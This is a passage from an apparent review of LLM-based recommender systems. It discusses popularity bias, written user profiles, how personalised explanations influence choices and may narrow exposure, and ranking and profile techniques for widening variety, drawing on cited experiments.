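|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the catalogue | 1,862 | 1,507 | 2,234 |
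| Items recommended by GPT-4 | 553 | 944 | 1,004 |
| Items recommended by collaborative filtering | 744 | 831 | 1,888 |
| Popularity with GPT-4 | 96 | 102 | 40 |
| Popularity with collaborative filtering | 100 | 153 | 44 |

GPT-4 covered less of the catalogue than collaborative filtering for films and books, but slightly more for music. It also recommended slightly less popular films and books, and much less popular music. Recommending only bestsellers would have covered 40 films and given a popularity of 182, which is far from GPT-4's results.

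Among users with at most ten interactions, GPT-4's film recommendations were more accurate than those of collaborative filtering, but also more popular on average (103 compared with 65). For music, GPT-4's recommendations were less popular (70 compared with 108). An LLM with little information about someone may recommend famous films by default, but it evidently doesn't favour popular items in every domain.

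The film results are also the least trustworthy, because GPT-4 had memorised much of the public MovieLens data. Di Palma and colleagues gave each user a single list, with no later choices or retraining, so they could not measure change over time.

### Popularity bias from training text

LLMs may favour famous titles because those titles appear more often in the training text, as Sabouri and colleagues suspected. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* that this can override what a user's history shows. It can also make an explanation misleading, if a film ranks first because it is famous but the explanation attributes the ranking to the user's taste.

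Their remedy uses short written statements about preferences, called guidelines, which resemble lines from a user profile. An LLM writes guidelines from users' histories, and software gathers similar ones into a pool. A small neural network then estimates how strongly each guideline applies to a given user and item, then again with the user and item blanked out, leaving only the item's popularity. Subtracting the second estimate from the first leaves the part that popularity can't explain.

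Suppose the guideline "enjoys acclaimed crime epics" scores 0.8 for Ines and a famous film, and 0.7 when both are blanked out. "Enjoys patient, carefully planned robberies" scores 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting the blanked-out score leaves 0.1 for the first guideline and 0.4 for the second. The LLM is therefore given the robbery guideline to help it pick a film, and Ines sees the same text as the explanation.

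When GPT-3.5 made the recommendations, the subtraction raised recall in the top two from 0.253 to 0.347 on MovieLens, from 0.309 to 0.329 on Amazon books and from 0.315 to 0.323 on Amazon CDs. In each test, the LLM chose from twenty items, eighteen of them picked at random, which is easier than the choice a real re-ranker faces.

The effect on exposure is less clear. Li and colleagues compared the method with two others that retrain the LLM to reduce popularity bias. For CDs and books, their method's top recommendations covered slightly more of the less popular half of the catalogue. But on all three datasets, its recommendations were more popular on average than those of either other method. On MovieLens, its top pick typically had about 32 past ratings, compared with about 19 for the better of the other two. The exposure results don't include an uncorrected LLM, so they can't show how strong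 the bias was or how much of it the method removed.

A profile with lines that would suit almost any fan of famous films will pull recommendations towards those films, even if every line is true. This may explain why LLM-written summaries led to recommendations of more popular items in the streaming study by Sabouri and colleagues. Builders who use written profiles could look for such lines by blanking out the user, as Li and colleagues do.

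### Profiles built from feedback

*InstructAgent* (Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each user their own LLM agent, which would sit between the user and the platform. The agent reorders the platform's ranked list to suit the user's written request. The researchers claim that the system, whose code they released as iAgent, reduces echo chambers.

The basic agent uses the request, the user's history and any background knowledge it can find. A fuller version adds a profile that it learns by trial and error. The LLM gets two items, one that the user chose and one picked at random, and predicts which the user preferred. It then gets the right answer, along with the user's review if there is one, and uses them to rewrite the profile. When a new request arrives, the agent selects the relevant parts of the profile and history. It never uses other people's behaviour, so the majority's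 tastes don't outweigh a minority taste.

This gives a rare comparison of the same LLM system with and without a learned profile. The profile is the main difference between the versions, though the fuller one also selects from the history. To test for echo chambers, Xu and colleagues weighted the hit rate by item popularity, aiming to reward systems that recommend less popular items.

| | Basic agent | With learned profile | Relative increase |
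|---|---|---|---|
| Books, right item in the top three | 48.99% | 53.51% | 9.2% |
| Books, weighted by popularity | 59.51% | 64.70% | 8.7% |
| Yelp, right item in the top three | 56.33% | 57.92% | 2.8% |
| Yelp, weighted by popularity | 62.74% | 64.48% | 2.8% |

The weighted scores rose almost exactly in step with the ordinary ones. The simplest reading is that the profile made the agent more accurate without changing how it treats popular items. Xu and colleagues take the higher weighted scores as evidence that the agent recommends more diverse items, but if the profile had made it better at finding obscure items in particular, the weighted scores should have risen more than the ordinary ones.

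The other echo chamber test measured how well the agent kept "advertisements" out of the top places. These were items from another catalogue, such as films added to a list of books. With the learned profile, the share of cases in which the agent kept them out of first place rose from 72 to 77 per cent for books and from 78 to 88 per cent for Yelp. That is useful to someone who asked for a book, but it doesn't show that she will see a wider range of books.

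The accuracy figures may also be too high. An LLM wrote each user's request using the review that the user later wrote of the right item. Xu and colleagues removed many requests that gave the answer away, but a request based on someone's reaction to a book will probably still be more helpful than one written before reading it. The right item may also have been easier to pick out because the other nine items in each list were random.

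The agent did not retrain a recommender on people's choices, so its results can't show how profiles affect exposure over time. None of the other studies here measured how much adding written profiles to a recommender narrows or widens what people are shown after several retrainings. The Spotify experiment had real users but no written profiles, and RecLoop had a feedback loop but gave its profiles only to the simulated users. Among the studies of written profiles, Sabouri and colleagues compared exposure with and without summaries, but only once and on past data. Google's live test counted the topics that viewers watched, not what they were shown.

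## How explanations change what people choose

An explanation can change what Ines watches, even though it doesn't change which films are in her row, by making her more willing to accept some of those films than others.

### The argument that explanations cause narrowing

An LLM bases its personalised explanations on the viewer's history, and Ines's history is mostly heist films. Explanations such as "Because you loved the planning in *Heat*" therefore appear under heist films and make her more likely to pick them. The service logs those viewings and uses them to write her next profile, so next month's explanations draw on a history that contains even more heist films.

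For this to happen, explanations have to help familiar kinds of film more than unfamiliar ones. Suppose Ines's row has seven films of a familiar kind and three of an unfamiliar kind, and she accepts each familiar film 30 per cent of the time and each unfamiliar one 20 per cent of the time. On average she picks 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 familiar films and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 unfamiliar ones. The table shows how explanations could change this (the figures are invented).

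| | Familiar films accepted | Unfamiliar films accepted | Unfamiliar share of her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 30% | 20% | 0.6 of 2.7, or 22% |
| Explanations help familiar films | 40% | 20% | 0.6 of 3.4, or 18% |
| Explanations help unfamiliar films | 30% | 35% | 1.05 of 3.15, or 33% |
| Explanations add ten points to both | 40% | 30% | 0.9 of 3.7, or 24% |

In the last row, acceptance rises by ten points for both kinds of film, from 20 to 30 per cent for unfamiliar films and from 30 to 40 per cent for familiar ones. The unfamiliar share still rises slightly, because acceptance of unfamiliar films grows by a larger proportion. Explanations narrow her choices only if they raise acceptance of familiar films by the larger proportion.

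Even when explanations help only familiar films, Ines picks as many unfamiliar films as before and adds more heist films. If she has time to watch everything she picks, she sees just as many unfamiliar films. But if she still watches only 2.7 films in total, the number of unfamiliar ones falls from 0.6 to about 0.48.

The feedback loop could make the difference much larger. Suppose the service fills each new row in the same proportions as her last choices. If *u* and *f* are the acceptance rates for unfamiliar and familiar films, the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar choices after *n* rows is

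(3/7) × (*u*/*f*)ⁿ

After three rows, unfamiliar films would make up 11 per cent of her choices without explanations, 5 per cent if explanations helped familiar films, and 40 per cent if they helped unfamiliar ones. Real services don't copy past choices so closely. The unfamiliar share falls from 22 to 11 per cent even without explanations, so explanations that help familiar films account only for the further fall to 5 per cent.

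### Praise and criticism

Explanations can change which film people pick, in either direction. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and liked. Three recommendation algorithms then jointly ranked the films each person hadn't seen. In each of twelve tasks, participants chose between three of these films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their own ranking.

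In most tasks, each film had an explanation made of four short points from reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". A balanced explanation had two points in favour and two against. In the slanted tasks, the researchers picked one of the three films at random and gave it three or four points in favour, or three or four against. The other two films kept balanced explanations.

| Explanations | Best match chosen | Middle match chosen | Weakest match chosen |
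|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Praise for the best match | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Praise for the middle match | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Praise for the weakest match | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Criticism of the best match | 37% | 34% | 29% |

People chose each film more often when it was praised. The weakest match's share rose from 32 to 38 per cent, which Balog and colleagues report as a relative increase of almost 19 per cent. Most of these figures have a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number.

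Balanced explanations may also have led people to choose the weakest match more often. People chose it 32 per cent of the time with balanced explanations and 26 per cent of the time with none. Balog and colleagues suggest that hearing both sides may encourage people to take a risk on a film they would otherwise skip. That would be an easy way to widen what people watch, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

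These explanations were not personalised, since everyone shown a given film with a given slant read the same text. Participants also had to choose one of the three films for an imaginary free rental on a journey, and they didn't then watch it. A weak match isn't always an unfamiliar kind of film. For Ines, it could be a heist film with a poor script.

### The same fact in different words

An LLM doesn't have to hide a film's faults to influence the choice. It can change how it words a single fact. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested this with 529 people, some choosing instant coffee and the others a hotel in Vienna:

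1. Participants selected the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool, and ranked them by importance.
2. A recommender found four items that matched. Two had a sustainability attribute, either eco-friendly packaging or an environmental certificate, and two didn't.
3. An LLM wrote a two-sentence explanation for each item, in one of four styles.
4. Participants picked the item they would consider buying or booking in real life.

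In all four styles, the explanations for the two less sustainable items covered only the participant's preferences. The styles differed in how they described the two more sustainable items. The odds in the table are relative to explanations that left sustainability out, and are adjusted for differences between participants.

| Style | What the LLM wrote about a certified hotel | Sustainable choices | Relative odds |
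|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing about the certificate | 51% | 1 |
| Plain disclosure | It has the certificate | 54% | 1.08 |
| Benefit | The certificate means that it does less harm to the environment | 69% | 2.39 |
| Other people | Many guests chose it for the certificate | 67% | 1.89 |

Two of the four items were sustainable, so picking at random would produce a sustainable choice 50 per cent of the time. Plain disclosure left choices close to that level. The other two wordings roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice, from about even at 51 per cent to better than two to one at 69 per cent. The results were much the same for coffee and hotels.

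People's ratings of the explanations did not predict these effects. Plain disclosure didn't change what people chose, yet it raised the explanations' usefulness ratings by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as the benefit wording did (0.50). A team that tests explanations only with a questionnaire could easily miss which ones influence choices.

The effects would probably be smaller on a real booking site. Halimeh and colleagues removed prices, ratings and real brand names, so participants had little information besides the features and the explanation. The sustainable items also carried a visual badge in every style except the first, because a pilot had suggested that text alone was much less effective. The badge can't explain the differences between the three styles that included it, but the wording might have less effect without it.

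The researchers checked that each item had the certificate or packaging the LLM mentioned, but they didn't check its claims about what other guests had chosen. A service that used such claims would need sales records to support them, or it would be persuading people with made-up information.

These results suggest that just labelling *Tokyo Story* "a Japanese drama, for a change" might do very little to persuade Ines to watch it, while a sentence about what she would get out of it might do more. But many people already value sustainability, and fewer may value unfamiliarity. All four items also matched what participants had asked for, so the study can't show whether wording can persuade people to choose something outside their usual tastes.

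### Personal reasons and the wish to watch

Feng and colleagues come closest to testing the kind of explanation that the narrowing argument describes. They asked 759 participants to tick the popular films they had already seen, and GPT-4 Turbo used these to recommend a film they hadn't. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive no explanation, a generic explanation that covered only the recommended film, or a contextualised one that linked it to films the participant had ticked, for example by comparing *Interstellar* to *Inception* and *Gladiator*.

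Participants then rated their willingness to watch each film from 1 to 7 and answered questions about the text. The "understanding" column combines answers to three questions about whether the text showed what the recommendation was based on, inspired trust, and would let them give feedback on how well the system understood their tastes.

| Explanation | Willingness to watch | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
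| None | 4.61 | 4.94 |
| Generic | 4.36 | 4.97 |
| Contextualised | 4.85 | 5.38 |

References to past films raised willingness by 0.24 points compared with no explanation and by 0.49 compared with a generic one. Adjusted for age, viewing habits and repeated ratings by the same person, the gain over no explanation was 0.28 (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.53), so the effect is probably real but could be tiny. The gain in understanding was larger, at 0.42 after the same adjustments.

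Surprisingly, people were less willing to watch a film with a generic explanation than with no explanation, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the adjustments. The style of the generic explanations may also have contributed. One of the printed examples calls *Interstellar* a "space burrito", and another compares the layers of a virtual world to a grandmother's lasagna. The contextualised examples contain fewer jokes, so some of the 0.49-point advantage could come from better prose rather than from the references to past films.

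Feng and colleagues also report that people were more willing to watch a film when the explanation mentioned more of their past films. Their analysis doesn't quite support this, because it estimates one effect of history length for all three groups together, and two of those groups saw no references to their history. Something else must explain at least part of the pattern. For instance, people who had already seen the films recommended early on got later recommendations and a longer history, and they may be keener on films.

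A smaller experiment with 140 people used a different LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willingness was again higher with contextualised explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A stated intention is also weaker evidence than a choice. Rating a film 5 instead of 4 takes no extra effort, while watching it takes two hours that Ines could spend on something else. Participants rated films one at a time, so an explanation could raise their willingness to watch every film without changing which one they would pick. People did make choices in the sustainability study, but its explanations drew on preferences they had just stated, while the film study's drew on past behaviour.

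### Which films gain most

None of these experiments measured the four acceptance rates in the invented example. Measuring them would require personalised explanations for both familiar and unfamiliar items. There is indirect evidence on both sides.

Some of the evidence supports the narrowing argument. Halimeh and colleagues cite work by Gkika and Lekakos in which persuasive explanations worked best for items that already suited the user's preferences. Several people Feng and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't watch a film that wasn't their type, regardless of the text. A 20-year-old woman said she was motivated most by the connection between the new film and films she had already watched. An LLM can easily make that connection for *Rififi*, but the connection would be tenuous for *Tokyo Story*.

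A personalised explanation can also put people off unfamiliar items. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff used explanations that could warn a viewer that a film belonged to "at least one genre you do not want to see". In one experiment, people gave higher initial ratings to films whose explanations mentioned only genres they liked, and lower ones to films with such warnings. But someone who dislikes musicals would probably rate a musical low without a warning, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

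Other evidence suggests that explanations help unfamiliar items more. In a study by Silva and colleagues, described by Said, personalising explanations made them more persuasive only when the recommendations were random. This makes sense because Ines can already see that a heist film suits her, but she needs more help judging a film from a genre she doesn't know.

Spotify's experience may also support this. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), Spotify found that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they learned why the service had recommended it. ZenML, a software company, reports more cautiously that people were up to four times more likely to click on recommendations with explanations, and that the effect was especially strong for less familiar, niche content. It attributes the effect to explanations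 that gave meaningful details about the artist or the music, which suggests that an item's own qualities can persuade people without any reference to their past listening.

Neither account gives the method or the size of the test, and Meta makes the LLM that Spotify used. Niche content can also be of a familiar kind. Explanations could lead Ines to heist films that few people watch, for example, while her range of genres stays the same.

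*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field experiment in which Alves and colleagues recommended books to everyone from both their preferred genres and others. One group also saw messages about how popular the books were or how much other readers or experts liked them. Halimeh and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such nudges work in the short run but can lower people's opinion of the recommendations and their intention to keep using the system. The messages didn't refer to the reader's own tastes, but the experiment shows that a few words beside an unfamiliar item can get people to choose it.

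Feng and colleagues ran only one test of this kind in their study, comparing comedies with adventure films. People were about 0.4 points less willing to watch the comedies, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to that gap. This is mild evidence that explanations raise or lower interest in different kinds of film about equally, but the comparison did not account for which genre each participant usually watched.

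Whether explanations narrow or broaden what people choose probably depends on what the LLM is prompted to write. Explaining how a film resembles the user's history favours films that do resemble it, while describing what is good about the film gives one unlike that history, such as *Tokyo Story*, a fair chance.

### Persuaded or well informed

An explanation could also lead Ines to pick a familiar film that she then doesn't enjoy. Tintarev and Masthoff ran four laboratory experiments, long before LLMs wrote explanations, to find out whether personalising an explanation helps people judge an item. Each followed the same procedure:

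1. Participants stated their favourite genres, actors or camera features, and how much each mattered to them.
2. They read an explanation of an item picked at random and rated how much they thought they would like it, from 1 to 7.
3. They found out more about the item. In three experiments they read reviews on Amazon, and in the fourth they watched the film, which was a short one.
4. They rated the item again.

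A good explanation gives people an accurate idea of the item, so their second rating should be close to their first. If someone expects a 6 and then gives a 3, the explanation has an error of 3. The table compares explanations that listed an item's features with ones that tailored the features to the participant. Satisfaction is how good people thought the explanation was when they first read it.

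| Experiment | Error, plain features | Error, personalised | Satisfaction, plain features | Satisfaction, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, with reviews | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, with reviews (revised) | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, with reviews | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

In the first three experiments, people liked the personalised explanations more but judged the items less accurately. Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalising was clearly harmful to people's judgement in most cases. That is a little strong, because the difference in errors was statistically significant only for cameras. Even there, participants could decline to give a first rating, and they did so 17 per cent of the time with plain features but 2 per cent with personalised ones. If they skipped the cameras they couldn't judge,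 that would make them look more accurate with plain features.

Both patterns reversed slightly for the short films. Many of the personalised explanations named actors or directors whom participants often hadn't heard of. People evidently like personalised explanations only when the details are meaningful to them.

The explanations were simple templates, and each experiment had fewer than fifty participants. An LLM could write more informative personalised explanations, but they might still mislead people in the same way. If Ines reads that *Rififi* resembles *Heat*, she may expect a film like *Heat* and overlook how *Rififi* differs.

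### What the service learns from a persuaded viewer

Any service that learns from what people watch uses a viewer's choices in her next profile, so that part of the narrowing argument is true by design. How much those choices change the profile depends on what the service records.

If a well-written explanation persuades Ines to start a mediocre heist film and she gives up after twenty minutes, a service that logs only clicks will count her choice as more evidence that she loves heists. A service that also logs ratings, or how much of a film people finish, may count the abandoned film as evidence that she doesn't, and her next profile could mention heists less. The effects of misleading explanations might therefore be partly corrected over time, but only if the service records signs that people were disappointed.

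Feng and colleagues noticed that the LLM tended to treat having seen a film as having liked it, although participants had only ticked films they had seen. They warn that explanations written this way could reinforce weak signals. If Ines once watched a musical with her sister, an LLM might write "because you enjoyed *Grease*". If that line gets her to click on another musical out of curiosity, her history now contains two. The mistake has broadened her recorded tastes, but towards films she doesn't want.

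A service can reduce the problem by logging which explanation accompanied each choice and giving less weight to choices made after a strongly persuasive one. But to set that weight, it would need to know how much the explanation had changed the user's behaviour, and nobody has measured this for personalised explanations over time.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have given some people personalised explanations and others none, then tracked the range of what they consumed over several weeks. The claim that explanations create a filter bubble is therefore untested, as is the claim that they broaden people's tastes. The Spotify podcast experiment in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* varied the recommendations, not the explanations for them. Feng and colleagues list the cumulative effect on what people consume among the questions their study leaves open.

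The closest trial tested nudges rather than explanations. *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) followed Spotify users for six weeks while they used a tool to explore a new genre of their choice. By the end, the tracks they played most had moved somewhat closer to that genre, but the extra exploration caused by the nudges gradually faded, as *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* notes. Unlike Ines, these users had also agreed to explore.

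Explanations might lose their effect in the same way. Participants in the sustainability study saw them once, whereas Ines would see twenty every evening and might soon stop reading them. Halimeh and colleagues note that nudges can weaken with repetition and often have much smaller effects in large-scale use than in academic studies. Both points apply equally to explanations that narrow people's choices and those that broaden them.

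A service could find out which films gain from explanations without waiting months. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on MovieLens that the service could adapt. For each user, the researchers grouped films with similar predicted ratings and randomly divided each group. MovieLens recommended some of the films. For others, it only asked users what they expected of them, which drew attention to the films without recommending them. Comparing the two sets of films separates the effect of noticing a film from the effect of having it recommended.

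The same design would work for explanations. For each viewer, the service would pick familiar and unfamiliar films with similar predicted ratings, then randomly give each film either a plain description or a personalised explanation of the same length. Counting what people watch would give the four acceptance rates. If plain descriptions led people to accept 30 per cent of familiar films and 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and personalised explanations raised only the second figure, to 25 per cent, the service would need roughly 2,400 showings of each combination to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. (This treats every showing as independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher.)

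Such a test is limited because films in a row compete with one another. When Balog and colleagues praised the middle film, the weakest match's share of choices fell from 32 to 21 per cent, although that film's own explanation hadn't changed. Similarly, a personalised explanation under *Rififi* could take viewers from *Tokyo Story* beside it. To measure the effect on a whole evening's viewing, the service has to randomise people instead of films, as in the audit procedure described earlier.

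## Ways to keep recommendations and explanations from narrowing exposure

If an audit shows that heist films are crowding everything else out of Ines's row, the service can change how it ranks films, what it puts in her profile and explanations, or how much control she has. Changing the ranking works soonest because it alters the row even if Ines never reads an explanation or opens a settings page.

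### Trading relevance for variety

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, name maximal marginal relevance (MMR) as a classical way to make a list more varied. The software fills the row one place at a time. For each place, it picks the film with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar film already in the row

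The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only relevance counts, and lower values favour variety.

Suppose Ines's row has three places and *Rififi*, with a relevance of 0.84, takes the first. With λ at 0.7, four other films compete for the second place (the figures are invented):

| | Relevance | Similarity to *Rififi* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topkapi* | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29 |
| *The Asphalt Jungle* | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28 |
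| *Tokyo Story* | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36 |
| A musical | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.08 |

*Tokyo Story* takes second place and *Topkapi* third. Ranking by relevance alone would have given Ines three heist films with a total relevance of 2.42. The new row has 2.24, so including one Japanese drama lowers the total predicted relevance by about 7 per cent. The outcome depends heavily on λ. With λ above about 0.8, all three films would be heists, and at 0.3 the musical would take third place, although Ines dislikes musicals.

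MMR can't make up for a bad profile. If Ines's profile omits the Japanese dramas, the relevance of *Tokyo Story* might be only 0.36. Its score would then be 0.19, and it would rank below both heist films unless the service lowered λ to about 0.6.

The method takes very little computation, but it can only choose among the candidates the first stage found. It also works on one row at a time, so it could show Ines the same varied films every month. Comparing each film with last month's rows as well as the current one would fix this. The right value of λ probably differs from person to person, since some people want much more variety than others.

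### Planning categories with an LLM

A service can also decide which categories to show before it picks any items. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, built a system called LERL that does this in three steps:

1. An LLM reads which categories the user has seen and how they responded. It chooses categories for the next list, avoiding any that have come up too often.
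2. A smaller model, which learns by trial and error from clicks, picks items within those categories.
3. At the end of the session, the LLM writes a short note on what kept the user satisfied. Later prompts include three such notes, mostly from the most satisfied users.

Xia and colleagues tested LERL on simulated users based on two sets of video-watching records. A session could last up to twenty lists of six videos. Sessions with LERL averaged 17.2 lists on the first dataset, compared with 14.4 for the best of eight other methods, and 16.4 on the second, compared with 13.3. LERL also had the highest total satisfaction on both datasets, which the simulator bases on clicks.

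The simulation behind those results favours LERL, because the simulated users leave sooner if consecutive lists repeat a category. A system that avoids repeating categories will therefore have longer sessions, whether or not real people would stay. Xia and colleagues' only direct evidence on variety is an example of three consecutive lists for one user, in which LERL repeated no category. They compared these lists with those of a method that doesn't aim for variety, although they had also tested one that does.

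LERL's effect on relevance varied by dataset. Its satisfaction per list equalled the best method's on the first but was 20 per cent lower on the second (0.637 against 0.800). LERL also needs a call to an LLM before every list. Because the notes describe what satisfied other people, they could lead the LLM to plan similar categories for everyone. Xia and colleagues did not measure the overlap between users.

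A builder who copies LERL's design should remove items outside the categories the LLM chose. LERL gives these items a score of 0, so they would rank above any item inside the categories that has a negative score.

### Weakening a dominant habit in the profile

Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Avoiding Over-Personalization with Rule-Guided Knowledge Graph Adaptation for LLM Recommendations*, leave the ranker alone and change the history that it reads. Their system looks for pairs of features that a user rates highly together, such as "Italian" and "tomato" in recipes. The strength of a pair is

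the sum of (rating − 2.5) over items with both features ÷ (2.5 × the number of items with the first feature)

where 2.5 is the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 5 stars. Suppose Ines has rated ten crime films, and six of them are heists with five stars each. The strength of "crime" and "heist" is (6 × 2.5) / (2.5 × 10) = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the system will alter her history the next time she asks for a crime film. It can do this in three ways:

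- **Soft:** it turns five stars into two and four into one, which keeps her heist films in the same order.
- **Hard:** it gives them all no stars.
- **Removal:** it deletes them from the history.

The system alters only some of the heist films. It uses practice requests to learn what share to alter, raising the share if the LLM still recommends heist films and lowering it if the LLM recommends something that isn't a crime film.

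Spadea and Seneviratne tested the method on recipes, with 20 users and ten requests each. These are four of the eight versions they compared:

| | Met the request and avoided the habit | Met the request but repeated the habit | Missed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Plain instruction to avoid the habit | 19% | 19% | 62% |
| Soft, with a share for each user | 32% | 22% | 46% |
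| Removal, with one share for everyone | 33% | 22% | 45% |

The paper concludes that the soft version works best and that each user needs a separate share. The figures don't support this, because removal with one share for everyone did slightly better on two of the three measures. With at most 200 requests per version, even the rise from 25 to 32 per cent could be due to chance.

Nearly half the recommendations didn't meet the request, which is a bigger problem for a real service than the tomatoes. The LLM had only 0.6 billion parameters. A larger one would probably meet more requests and follow a plain instruction more reliably, in which case a service might not need to alter the history.

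Lowering ratings also makes the history false. If the same LLM writes the explanations, it may tell Ines that she disliked *Heat*. Removal is safer because it leaves the history incomplete but true. With either method, the service should alter a temporary copy and keep the original for the profile Ines sees.

### Explaining what people avoid

Adding *Tokyo Story* to the row achieves little if Ines always skips it. In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner ran two US experiments, with 150 and 200 participants, to test whether a line of text can get people to choose a topic they usually avoid.

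Participants named their favourite and least favourite kinds of news, then chose between two recommended articles, one of each kind. They made this choice once for hard news, such as politics, and once for soft news, such as sport. The article of the least favourite kind usually came with a short claim that addressed a common reason for avoiding news. The claim for distrust was that the article "has been fact-checked for accuracy". Other claims were that it gave key points without unnecessary detail, that it focused on solutions, and that 82 per cent of local readers of the participant's age recommended it.

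People chose the avoided topic 22 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 29 per cent in the second. None of the explanations raised this rate significantly, even though participants found them clear and fairly useful. In the second experiment, the rate for soft news was 17 per cent without explanations and 24 per cent with them. For hard news it was 34 and 35 per cent. Both differences could be chance. The explanation about local readers did best in both experiments, but its effect was not significant either.

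The title's "fail to persuade" is a little strong. The second experiment showed each version only about 67 times, so a single explanation would have needed to raise choices by roughly 20 percentage points to have a good chance of reaching significance. The choice was also unusually hard because people had to choose between their least favourite topic and their favourite. An explanation might do more for a topic that someone merely neglects, as Ines neglects documentaries.

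People chose the avoided topic more often when they reported that the explanations had caught their attention. In the first experiment, each extra point on a five-point attention scale was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing it. Forstner and colleagues suggest making explanations more prominent. But participants rated their attention after choosing, and someone who picked an article may simply remember its explanation better. A service could test whether prominence increases these choices by randomly varying the size or position of the explanations.

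The experimenters assigned the lines to articles at random, whereas a real service could use them only where they were true.

#### Several points of view

Zhou and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation with 100 people. Each person received a fixed list of twelve films, six from genres they liked and six from other genres. Half the participants discussed the films with one LLM persona that closely resembled them. The others had three personas, each resembling them in only one respect: age and gender, taste in films, or personality. The researchers hoped that participants might try an unfamiliar film after hearing why someone partly like them enjoyed it.

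Participants with three personas found the recommendations more novel (4.09 against 3.72 out of 5). The films they added to their watchlists, pooled across participants, also covered a broader mix of genres (entropy of 0.92 against 0.76). But there was no significant difference when each person's choices were measured separately. The three personas may have made people's choices less alike, but there is no good evidence that they widened any individual's range.

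This was a limited kind of behaviour change, since a watchlist records what people intend to watch. Three personas also require more LLM calls and give people more to read. The extra personas did less to improve how accurate participants found the recommendations if they were more conscientious.

#### Showing people what they miss

An explanation can also describe the whole profile instead of a single film. Tintarev, Rostami and Smyth (2018), in *Knowing the unknown*, compared a bar chart with a chord diagram, which arranges categories around a circle and draws bands between related ones. Both charts show people their "blind spots", the parts of a catalogue they haven't explored. In a study of 70 people, the chord diagram was better for finding blind spots, while the bar chart was better for showing what a profile already contained.

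The study tested what people understood but didn't measure whether their behaviour changed. Ines might see that she never watches documentaries and be happy with that. A display of this kind is easy to produce from a viewing log, but it needs categories that match the distinctions she cares about.

### Steering with words

If a user's recommendations have narrowed, they can add a request to a written profile in ordinary language, which they can't do with a behavioural embedding. Fazelnia and colleagues tested this at Spotify by adding a request such as "more jazz" to a listener's profile, embedding the text again and checking which tracks ranked highest.

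Requests for more of a genre or mood worked for all eight genres and moods tested, raising the average share of matching tracks in the top twenty from 56 to 74 per cent. Requests that described a situation, such as "music for falling asleep", changed the results more than requests for a genre or mood. Adding the request to the existing profile worked better than having an LLM rewrite the whole profile. This was an offline test of rankings, so it doesn't show whether listeners liked the results or went on to hear a wider range of music.

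#### Why "no electronic music" backfires

The request "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music. An embedding mainly captures what a text is about, so adding "no" reverses the meaning of the request but barely changes its embedding.

Suppose an embedding has one number for rock and one for electronic music. Tom's profile is (0.8, 0.1), so an electronic track at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 for him. He then adds the sentence "no electronic music" to his profile, and it gets the same embedding as the track, (0.1, 0.9). If that sentence has a weight of one fifth, his profile becomes (0.66, 0.26) and the track scores 0.07 + 0.23 = 0.30. His request to avoid electronic music has raised the track's score by about 75%.

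Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that negative requests need explicit reasoning or a filter. A builder could add one like this:

1. An LLM splits the request into a direction ("none") and a topic ("electronic music").
2. The service stores the request separately and leaves it out of the text that it embeds.
3. For "none", the service removes every track with that label from the candidates. For "less", it subtracts a penalty from their scores or limits their number.

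The filter should act on the final list of candidates, or a behavioural embedding could bring the electronic tracks back.

#### More and less in films

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, found the same failure with films. They tested requests for more or less of 94 features (19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies"). For each request, they ranked 100 films, half with the feature and half without, and measured how much the request changed the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranked above one without it.

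| Ranking method | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Score from an LLM | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Score from an LLM that knows which films have the feature | +0.130 | −0.168 |

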